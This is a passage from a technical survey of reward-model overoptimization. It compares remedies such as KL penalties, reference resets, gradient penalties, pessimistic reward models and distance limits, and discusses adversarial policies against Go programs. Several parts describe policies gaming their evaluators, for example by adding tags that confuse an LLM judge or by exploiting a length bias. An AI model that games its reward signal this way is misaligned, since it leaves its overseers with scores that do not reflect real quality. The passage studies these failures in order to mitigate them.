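Stopping the first two runs at d = 9 would make the slower one look much better, and stopping them at d = 2 would make it look worse. Only the peaks show that nothing has improved. The peak's height also doesn't depend on how we measure the amount of optimization, because a different horizontal axis only moves the peak sideways.

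A slower pace can still be useful because it makes it easier to stop training at a good moment, though it doesn't remove the need to stop. The original gold reward stays within 10% of its peak from d = 2.6 to d = 6.6, and at half the pace it does so from d = 5.3 to d = 13.3.

Gao and colleagues found that enlarging the proxy produced a real improvement. In reinforcement learning, β fell smoothly as the proxy grew, while α hardly changed, as the last column of the table shows. The size of the policy mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher level than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and so gained less from training, but the gold reward of both peaked at almost the same KL distance.

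They also calculated what would happen if people labelled new answers during training and the reward model learned from them. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, and each has the same constants, the total gain is

R = d(α − β log d + β log k).

This multiplies both the distance and the height of the peak by k. With two rounds and the original constants, the peak is 1.79 at d = 9.0, twice as high as the half-pace peak at the same distance. Gao and colleagues did not test this and expect the formula to fail when the rounds are too short.

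### What to plot the gold reward against

The number of training steps is the easiest measure of optimization to use but the least informative. Halving the step size stretches the curve, as in the two-dimensional example at the start, and changing the scale of the evaluator's score can stretch it too.

KL distance removes this effect if the policy follows the same path at a different speed. But KL distance can also grow while the proxy's score and the gold reward stay the same, for example if the policy learns to open every answer with "Certainly". A very small but well-chosen change can also alter behavior a great deal. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL distance than best-of-n sampling, both to improve the gold reward and to make it decline. They therefore advise against using KL distance to compare different optimization methods.

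The way experimenters estimate the KL distance matters too. For best-of-n sampling, Coste and colleagues used the exact formula. For PPO, they averaged half the square of the log-ratio between the new and old probabilities of an answer, which varies less between samples than the log-ratio itself and is never negative. This estimate equals the true distance if the log-ratio is 2 for every answer, but if the log-ratio is 20, the estimate is 200 and the true distance is 20. So the distance of 8.4 that their best-of-n searches reached is not on the same scale as the 150 at which they cut off most PPO plots.

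The algorithm raises the proxy's own score. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against that score, best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. This axis works well for comparing two optimizers on the same evaluator, but not for comparing an ordinary evaluator with a hardened one, because their scores may be on different scales.

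Distance from the training data is the measure closest to the suspected cause of the decline. Zhou and colleagues measured it for robot actions. For text, the measured distance depends on how the experimenter represents the answers. Distance also doesn't reveal errors within the data, such as a preference for long summaries.

### Penalties that change the policy's path

Gao and colleagues tested whether a KL penalty improves the curve or only stops the policy earlier. They varied the strength of the penalty and plotted gold reward against the policy's KL distance from its starting point. All the runs followed the same curve, so the penalty had the same effect as early stopping. At a given distance, it raised the proxy's score but not the gold reward, which widened the gap between them. They caution that the result may be sensitive to the training settings.

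*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) reports that changing the reference point of the penalty does improve the curve. The paper used reference resets, in which the penalty measures the distance from a recent copy of the policy instead of the original one. If resets only let the policy move further, a weaker ordinary penalty should work as well. In theory, the best policy after i resets is the same as the best policy under an ordinary penalty i times weaker. But with a 1-billion-parameter policy that summarized Reddit posts, no strength of the ordinary penalty matched the gold rewards that resets achieved at the same KL distances.

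Resets increased the share of summaries that the gold model preferred to a reference for three of the four policies, from 62 to 78 per cent, 69 to 76 per cent, and 54 to 70 per cent. The share for the fourth policy stayed at about 82 per cent. The gold model also labelled the training data, so these figures don't measure errors that come from the labels.

Ackermann and colleagues attribute the effect to the flatness of the solution. After each reset, the policy gradient grew and then shrank as training continued past the point where the reward stopped rising. As it shrank, the reward model became more accurate on the policy's current answers. Their theory assumes that the true reward changes by a limited amount between similar answers, so a reward model whose score jumps between two similar answers must be wrong about their difference. Such jumps are rarer at a flat maximum. The proof covers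 continuous actions but not text.

They then penalized the squared length of the policy gradient directly and dropped the KL penalty. On a set of general instructions they stopped each method early, which makes the comparison closer to one between peaks. The largest policy won 59.2 per cent of comparisons when trained with the gradient penalty and 52.8 per cent when trained with the best KL penalty. In a separate test on math problems, the reward came from a small language model acting as judge. A 0.5-billion-parameter policy trained with no penalty learned to add brackets and HTML tags that confused the judge. Its accuracy ended at 21 per cent, compared with 24 per cent with a KL penalty and 41 per cent with the gradient penalty. Accuracy on math problems is an independent gold measure, but these figures are from the end of training, so they reflect the decline after the peak as well as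 its height.

A flat maximum can also be wrong. If the reward model consistently overrates a whole region of answers, the gradient penalty could steer the policy towards that region. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge this risk but did not observe it.

Changing the curve also doesn't always improve it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) studied methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4-judged win rates in place of the gold reward and found the same rise and decline. With loose limits on KL distance, the policies did best after training on only a quarter of the data.

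One of their experiments added a length penalty, since DPO tends to make answers longer. The curve changed but still declined, because the policy had other errors to exploit besides length. The decline was perhaps larger than before, and at small KL distances the penalized policy did worse than the ordinary one.

The same study shows why fitted constants are poor evidence. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, but a quadratic in d, the form Gao and colleagues had used for best-of-n sampling, fitted them about equally well. The constants α and β have different meanings in the two formulas, so a change in either means little unless the measured peak changes too.

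### How far more data can raise the peak

More preference data also improved the gold reward in the experiments of Gao and colleagues, but they found no simple law for it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min{log M, K},

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL distance that the policy may use.

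Their argument treats the gold rewards of different answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A set of M comparisons involves at most 2M answers and says nothing about any others. The policy therefore can't do better on average than choosing the best of those 2M. The best of many normal draws improves very slowly as the number of draws grows, which is where the logarithm comes from. If a fraction p of the answers suits a given prompt, then

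gain ≤ σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

More data raises the curve, but 500 times as much raises the limit set by the data by only 37 per cent when p = 1, from 3.8σ with 600 comparisons to 5.2σ with 300,000. The KL distance worth using rises from about 7 to about 13.

In this model, the gold reward doesn't have to fall once the policy passes the useful distance. An ideal proxy would score each answer by its expected gold reward given the data. Optimizing further against that proxy would never lower the expected gold reward, which would level off. The decline therefore happens because real reward models fall short of this ideal.

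Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They searched through up to 8,192 answers per prompt and recorded the highest gold reward for each amount of data, M. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √log M explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in these peaks, compared with 99.0 per cent for a line in log M and only 80.3 per cent for a line in √M. The experiment therefore hardly distinguishes √log M from log M, but √M fits much worse.

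The largest search corresponds to a KL distance of about 8. If p is close to 1, the biggest datasets could have supported a longer search, and their true peaks may be higher than measured. The experiments selected or reweighted existing answers and did not train a policy, so it is uncertain whether the law holds for reinforcement learning.

### How to run the comparison

To separate a better curve from a slower one, an experiment needs the following steps.

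1. Choose an independent gold measure. It should not have labelled the training data or helped to select the settings. Afrin and Shihab showed that an ensemble's own scores can't reveal an error its members share, and a gold model that supplied the labels has a similar blind spot. Human ratings and checkable answers are better, though people can also prefer answers that only look right.
2. Use the same axes for both evaluators. Plot the gold reward against both training steps and KL distance, and estimate the distance in the same way each time.
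3. Tune the baseline as carefully as the remedy, including its KL penalty, and continue both runs past their peaks.
4. Repeat the runs with several random seeds, and find the peak of each run before averaging.
5. Stretch the horizontal axis of one curve and see whether it then matches the other. If it does, the remedy changed only the pace. If its peak is higher by more than the variation between seeds, the remedy improved the curve.

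The third step takes a lot of compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) ran PPO for 15 epochs to make sure overoptimization appeared. Even the 10,000-step runs of Coste and colleagues may not have gone far enough, because their KL penalty alone can keep a policy close to its starting point. A run that hasn't peaked can still show that a method is better, and not just slower, if its gold reward is already above the baseline's peak.

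The order of operations in the fourth step matters because averaging curves that peak at different distances lowers the peak. Suppose one run peaks at 0.90 when d = 4.5 and another peaks at 0.90 when d = 9.0. Their average never exceeds 0.85. If a remedy only made the peaks occur at the same distance, its average curve would look higher although no single run had improved. Random noise can also mislead, because the highest point of a noisy curve is usually above the true peak. The experimenter can avoid this by locating the peak on one set of prompts and measuring its height on another.

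### How the published results compare

Few published experiments follow all of these steps, so most of the verdicts below are provisional.

| Remedy | Study | What changed | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger reward model | Gao and colleagues | Curve | β fell while α stayed almost constant |
| KL penalty | Gao and colleagues | Pace | Same gold reward at the same KL distance |
| Length penalty | Rafailov and colleagues | Curve, but not clearly for the better | Worse at small distances, and still declined |
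| Reference resets | Ackermann and colleagues | Curve | No strength of KL penalty matched them |
| Ensemble with different fine-tuning seeds | Coste and colleagues | Probably curve | Higher gold reward for the same best-of-n search, but the gold model supplied the labels |
| Ensemble with different pretraining seeds | Eisenstein and colleagues | Curve | Higher best gold reward at all three model sizes, though shared errors remained |
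| One reward model with three scoring heads | *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* | Undecided | Less decline than with one head, which a slower pace could also explain |
| Adversarial answers | Bukharin and colleagues | Mostly pace | Two to three times as many useful steps, but only a slightly higher peak |
| Adversarial edits to text | Tamber and colleagues | Undecided, perhaps curve | Slightly better answers with less movement, at only two penalty strengths |
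| Flattened image reward | Kim and Sim | Undecided | Higher scores from related reward models, including the one used in training |
| Reversing doubtful advantages (SignCert-PO) | Ono and colleagues | Curve, for one policy | Final gold reward above the baseline's best at any point |

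## Whether local robustness survives unlimited optimization

An overoptimization curve ends where the experimenter stopped training. An evaluator that looks safe on the curve could still fail under more optimization, and there is a general argument for expecting it to:

1. Hardening protects an evaluator only near labelled data, for instance within the radius used in adversarial training.
2. Nothing confines the optimizer to that radius.
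3. Many small steps can end far from the data, even if no single step is long enough to do much harm.
4. With enough optimization, the protection therefore no longer covers the place where the optimizer ends up.

The attacker in adversarial training starts every search from a training example, whereas the optimizer starts each step where its last one ended.

### How the guarantee weakens with distance

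As explained earlier, a slope bound makes the largest possible error proportional to the distance from accurate data. Let L and L* be the largest slopes of the evaluator f̂ and the intended objective f. If f̂ can also be wrong by up to ε at the labelled inputs, then at any input x that lies a distance D from the nearest one,

f̂(x) − f(x) ≤ ε + (L + L*)D.

With ε = 0.1 and both slopes at most 1, the evaluator can overstate the true value by up to 0.3 at a distance of 0.1, and by up to 20.1 at a distance of 10. A thousand steps of length 0.01 cover a distance of 10 if they all point the same way. If they pointed in random directions, the optimizer would typically end only about 0.3 from its start. A steady false slope, such as a reward model's bias toward length, keeps the steps aligned.

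The bound is a worst case, so real errors may grow more slowly. In the earlier two-dimensional example, though, the spurious term 2a₂ does grow in proportion to distance.

Physical limits can also cap the distance. If a robot has three torques that each range from −1 to 1, no two actions are more than 3.5 apart, so the same constants bound the overstatement at about 7. But that bound is useless if the true returns of all actions differ by less than 7.

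### Small errors under strong optimization

Many algorithms restrain the optimizer with a KL penalty instead of a fixed distance. The best policy under such a penalty has the form

π(a) ∝ base(a) × exp(βQ̂(a)),

where base is the starting policy and β is the inverse of the penalty's weight. A higher β means stronger optimization.

Suppose the critic Q̂ differs from the true Q by at most ε at every action. We can compare the policy that follows Q̂ with the one that follows Q. For any action, the ratio of their densities is exp(β(Q̂ − Q)) times the ratio of two constants that make each policy's probabilities add up to 1. Each of these factors is at most exp(βε), so the densities can differ by a factor of up to

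exp(2βε).

This is 2.7 when βε = 0.5 and about 22,000 when βε = 5. The worst case occurs when the critic overrates one action by ε and underrates all the others by ε. If the correct policy takes that action one time in 10,000, the policy derived from this critic takes it about three times in 10,000 when βε = 0.5 and 69 per cent of the time when βε = 5.

Dong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching*, derive the same density ratio and use it to prove a lemma on how critic errors affect the whole policy. The KL distance between the two policies is at most 2βε. Their total variation, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of actions, is at most

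½(exp(2βε) − 1).

The second formula overstates the largest possible overall effect. Total variation never exceeds 1, but the formula is already above 1 at βε = 0.55. The exact worst case is tanh(βε/2), which is 0.24 at βε = 0.5, where the lemma gives a bound of 0.86. The exponential growth therefore applies to individual rare actions, not to the policy as a whole.

The lemma also assumes that the error stays below ε at every action, even far from the data. If the critic is accurate only near the data, the distance bound replaces ε, and the exponent grows with D. The starting policy counteracts this by making distant actions rare. If the starting policy is normal with standard deviation s, a constant false slope g in the critic shifts the optimized policy's mean by βgs². With s = 0.2 and g = 2, the shift is 0.08 at β = 1 and 8 at β = 100. The penalty slows this drift, but the mean can still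 move past any fixed distance if β can rise without limit.

### Light and heavy tails

How well a KL penalty works also depends on how often the starting policy produces answers with extreme errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) compares light-tailed errors, which are very rarely extreme, with heavy-tailed errors, which are extreme more often. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, loosening the penalty lets the best policy reach arbitrarily high true quality. The errors slow its progress, much as in the earlier example of choosing among candidates with normally distributed errors. If the errors are heavy-tailed, some policies earn arbitrarily high scores but are no better than the starting policy.

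Such a policy has to change very little. Suppose, for example, that the chance of an error larger than t is 1/t², so the starting policy gives an answer with an error above a million once in a trillion times. A new policy gives such answers 0.1 per cent of the time and otherwise behaves as before. Its average score is about 2,000 higher, but its KL distance from the starting policy is only about 0.02. If the errors were normal with standard deviation 1, the same KL distance could raise the average score by at most 0.2. True quality doesn't improve, because 99.9 per cent of the answers are unchanged and the rest are of ordinary quality.

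Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of reward models by searching over texts, and found them consistent with light-tailed error. They warn that future sources of reward could have heavier tails.

Light tails don't rule out a decline if the errors depend on quality. In the two-dimensional example, let the starting policy draw both components of the action from a standard normal distribution. The spurious term 2a₂ is then also normal, and therefore light-tailed. As β rises, the average action moves along the line (s, 2s), with s = β/(1 + β), and the average value of J is

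−1 + 2s − 2.5s².

It rises from −1 to −0.6 at s = 0.4 and then falls towards −1.5, which is worse than the starting policy. The actions that the critic overrates most have a large a₂, which lowers J. This kind of dependence could explain why gold rewards decline in experiments even though the measured tails look light.

### Hardened Go programs

Go is a favorable test for robustness because the rules determine the winner and the best programs play far better than people. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained adversaries that won more than 97 per cent of their games against KataGo, a leading Go program, running at superhuman settings. The adversaries won by leading KataGo into serious blunders rather than by playing Go well, and human experts could learn to do the same. The weakness persisted in versions of KataGo trained against the attack.

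*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defenses: training on positions constructed by hand, repeated rounds of adversarial training, and a different network architecture. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained adversaries defeated all three. Most of the reliable new attacks were variants of the old "cyclic" attack, in which the program misjudges the safety of a ring-shaped group of stones. The defenses therefore failed to generalize even within a known class of attack.

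A newly trained adversary resembles an optimizer that starts fresh against a frozen evaluator, but the adversary trains specifically to make the Go program lose, whereas ordinary training on a reward model often ends up exploiting milder faults. Later work on reward models has also had better results. Adv-RM's attack stopped succeeding after two rounds of retraining, although Bukharin and colleagues repeated only their own kind of attack.

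### Limiting the distance

If errors grow with distance, the optimizer can be safer if it searches only near the data. Let x̂ be the highest-scoring input within a distance D of the data, let x* be the truly best one there, and write B for ε + (L + L*)D. The evaluator is wrong by at most B throughout this region, so

f(x̂) ≥ f̂(x̂) − B ≥ f̂(x*) − B ≥ f(x*) − 2B.

The chosen input is at most 2B worse than the best one in the region, no matter how hard the optimizer searches. Increasing D lets the optimizer reach better inputs but weakens the guarantee.

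*Q-Learning with Adjoint Matching* (Li and Levine, 2026) applies a KL limit to flow policies, which turn noise into an action in small steps. Its algorithm, QAM, trains the policy towards base × exp(βQ̂), where the base policy imitates the dataset. QAM takes the critic's gradient at the finished action and carries it back through the earlier steps using the derivatives of the frozen base policy. The trained policy then learns to shift each step in the resulting direction. Unlike QFQL, QAM never applies the critic to unfinished actions. It also avoids using the trained policy's own derivatives, which could multiply from step to step.

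QAM keeps β fixed during training, and Dong and colleagues found that this can fail badly. They tested it on Robomimic, a set of robot-arm tasks with human demonstrations of mixed quality. On a task with a can, QAM's training loss rose above 10²⁰ and its success rate fell from over 80 per cent to almost zero, despite gradient clipping. The same collapse occurred at most other settings they tried, on this task and on a lifting task.

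They attribute the collapse to the exponential amplification in their lemma. But the lemma compares policies that have each fully adapted to one of two fixed critics, so it can't by itself explain a diverging loss. Feedback between the actor and the critic may have contributed.

Their remedy, TRQAM, sets a budget for the KL distance and adjusts a weight λ that holds the policy close to the base:

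λ ← max(0, λ + η(measured KL distance − budget)).

With η = 0.01, a budget of 0.5 and a measured distance of 2.5, one update raises λ by 0.02. When the policy is within its budget, λ falls and the policy can move further. For a normal distribution with a fixed spread, the mean can move by at most one standard deviation with a budget of 0.5, and by at most 2.8 standard deviations with a budget of 4.

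TRQAM remained stable on Robomimic. On 50 offline tasks from OGBench, with eight random seeds each, it succeeded 68 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent for QAM and 46 per cent for the best earlier method. Dong and colleagues also tried adding an ordinary KL penalty to QAM's loss, with the same rule for adjusting its weight. This also prevented the collapse, but the KL distance drifted well above its budget of 0.1, and success rates were lower. A strong critic gradient can outweigh a penalty in the loss. TRQAM applies λ inside the process that generates the actions, and its KL distance stayed close to the budget.

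Dong and colleagues chose the budget for each group of OGBench tasks by trying values from 0.5 to 4 and comparing actual success rates, which a purely offline method couldn't observe. Tight budgets were best on most tasks, but on one large puzzle, success kept improving as the budget grew. How far from the data the critic's scores remain reliable can't be determined from the scores alone.

A follow-up by some of the same researchers, Dong, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Q-Learning with Scalar Adjoint Matching*, also changes the critic. Their algorithm, SQAM, adds to the critic's loss

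c × (Q̂(s, a_π) − Q̂(s, a)),

where a_π is the action the policy has just produced, a is the recorded one, and c sets the strength of the penalty. This lowers the score at the point where the policy takes its gradient. It reduces the slope from the recorded action towards the new one, whether that slope is false or real.

SQAM achieved an average success rate of 75 per cent, compared with 68 for TRQAM. It gained between 18 and 35 points on the four hardest groups of tasks, but fell from 81 to 58 per cent on tasks with two cubes and from 99 to 85 on the large puzzle. On two of the hardest groups, neither fitting the critic only on recorded actions nor penalizing the distance between the policy's actions and the recorded ones helped much. SQAM's value penalty also did better on those two groups than a penalty on the length of the critic's action-gradient. SQAM keeps TRQAM's KL budget by default,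 so most of its results reflect both the budget and the value penalty.

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) restricts which tokens a language model's policy may choose, rather than how far the policy moves. One network learns to predict both the reward and the next token in the preference data. The algorithm assigns the lowest possible value to any token that the data don't support at a given point in an answer.

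In one test, a reward model agreed with a gold model on 75.9 per cent of comparisons when the policy's answer contained only fragments supported by the reward model's training data, and on 58.1 per cent when it didn't. The reward model is therefore much less reliable on answers that go beyond that data. But the two models also disagreed on about a quarter of the comparisons with supported answers, and a policy can exploit those errors while staying within the data.

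### Relabelling where the optimizer goes

A limit can also move with the policy if training collects new data. Kim, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *QF3*, use this in an online algorithm for flow policies. The program takes an action from the replay buffer, mixes it with noise as if it were only a fraction τ finished, and lets the policy complete it in one step. Before the critic scores the result, the program clips each component of the policy's velocity to within α of the value that would reproduce the recorded action. The critic therefore sees only actions whose components lie within

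(1 − τ)α

of those of a recorded action. With α = 0.5 and τ = 0.8, this distance is 0.1. When a component exceeds the limit, the critic's gradient for it becomes zero, and only an imitation term acts, which pulls the policy back towards the recorded action.

Without the clip, learning on a simulated humanoid collapsed even at a tenth of the usual learning rate. The clip was useful beyond the unstable early phase, because 15 to 18 per cent of action components still exceeded the limit after 500,000 steps on the two robots that Kim and colleagues examined.

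The clip limits how far the policy can move in each update, but not how far it can move in total. As the policy improves, its new actions enter the replay buffer with the rewards they actually earned. The policy can still end up far from where it began, but the region covered by labelled data moves with it.

In the distance bound, every new set of accurate labels resets D. With the constants used earlier, relabelling every 10 steps in a 1,000-step run limits the possible overstatement to 0.3 instead of 20.1, but it takes 100 rounds of labelling. Each round would need new human judgments for language models, or new laboratory measurements for proteins.

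Relabelling can't correct a bias in the labels, such as a preference for saturated pictures, and it must continue as long as the optimization does. Repeated rounds of adversarial training did not protect the Go programs from adversaries trained after the last round.

### Pessimism at every distance

When new labels are unavailable, another possibility is an evaluator whose score never exceeds the true value. Suppose ascent starts at x₀, where the score is within ε of the truth, and ends at x̂. Then

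f(x̂) ≥ f̂(x̂) ≥ f̂(x₀) ≥ f(x₀) − ε.

The result can't be more than ε worse than the starting point, however far the optimizer travels.

If the measurements are exact and the true slope is at most L*, such an evaluator is easy to construct:

f̂(x) = max over labelled inputs xᵢ of (f(xᵢ) − L*‖x − xᵢ‖).

However, its highest point is always the best labelled input, so the optimizer would only return an example already in the data. Finding a better input requires stronger assumptions about the objective.

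Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, assume that the true reward is among the functions their reward model can represent. Their method, PET, starts from an ordinary reward model and fine-tunes it to minimize

score of the best of 64 answers − score of a reference answer + β × error on the preference data.

Here β sets the weight of the preference data. The first two terms lower the scores of the answers that a search would select, and the last term keeps the reward model consistent with people's recorded choices.

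They claim that a policy trained on the resulting reward needs no KL penalty. To test this, they used PPO to train a 1-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts. The table gives the percentage of summaries that a larger language model preferred to human-written ones, with the KL distance in brackets.

| Reward model | With KL penalty | Without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2 (9.2) | 7.2 (192.6) |
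| Pessimistic | 36.0 (11.6) | 40.8 (114.0) |

Pessimism prevented the collapse seen with the ordinary reward model. But the resulting policy was only 0.6 points better than one trained in the usual way, so in this test pessimism replaced the KL penalty without clearly improving on it. Xu and colleagues tried only one penalty weight, and a better-tuned one might have helped more with either reward model.

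They also report only the end of one fixed-length training run, not an overoptimization curve, so the unpenalized policy might have got worse with more training. Their theorem doesn't rule this out, because it applies only to best-of-n policies that the data cover well. A best-of-64 policy has a KL distance of at most 3.2, so a policy at 114 is probably far outside the range of optimization that the reward model was trained to withstand, even if the two figures aren't exactly comparable.

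Best-of-n sampling tests only part of the range of optimization. Answers selected by the pessimistic reward model won 38.2 per cent of comparisons when chosen from 16 candidates and 36.8 per cent when chosen from 128, while the ordinary model's win rate rose from 28.4 to 34.2 per cent. The advantage of pessimism therefore shrank from 9.8 points to 2.6, and the ordinary model showed no decline for pessimism to prevent. This is good evidence that PET helps at moderate levels of optimization, but weak evidence that it helps under unlimited optimization.

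### Turner's objection

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, questions whether we should build systems that need such a robust evaluator. In *Don't Align Agents to Evaluations of Plans* (2022), he considers designs in which one part scores plans and another searches for the plan with the highest score. Because the search selects only by score, it treats a bad plan that the evaluator overrates the same as a good plan with the same score. A more powerful search therefore needs a more reliable evaluator, and an unlimited search needs one with no exploitable errors anywhere.

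Turner compares two children. One wants to work hard at school, and the other wants to find plans that his mother would rate highly. Only the second has a reason to look for plans that mislead her. Turner would therefore rather train systems to care about the objective itself. Such systems could make many errors of judgment without causing disaster, because they would not be searching for those errors.

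Design optimization fits his description closely, since the program only adjusts a design to raise its score on the surrogate. Training on a reward model fits less well, because the reward model changes the policy's weights during training, but the finished policy does not necessarily search for high scores when it answers a prompt.

But that difference doesn't prevent exploitation. Eisenstein and colleagues' policies had no built-in search for high scores, yet training with PPO led them to overuse lists. Turner's proposal also needs a training method, and if that method relies on a learned evaluator, the evaluator's errors can still shape the system.

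Another answer is that a system that cares about the objective must still compare its own plans, and its comparisons will contain errors. If it searched for the plan it rated highest, it could choose one that it had overrated. Turner replies that such a system would have reason to avoid that kind of search, because a plan that merely fools it would not achieve what it cares about. This reply depends on the system being able to recognize when a search is likely to mislead it.

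His objection also applies less strongly to a limited search. In Zhou and colleagues' robot experiments, best-of-16 sampling worked well with the same critic whose gradient misled QFQL. The critic only had to rank 16 plausible actions, which is much easier than scoring every possible action correctly.
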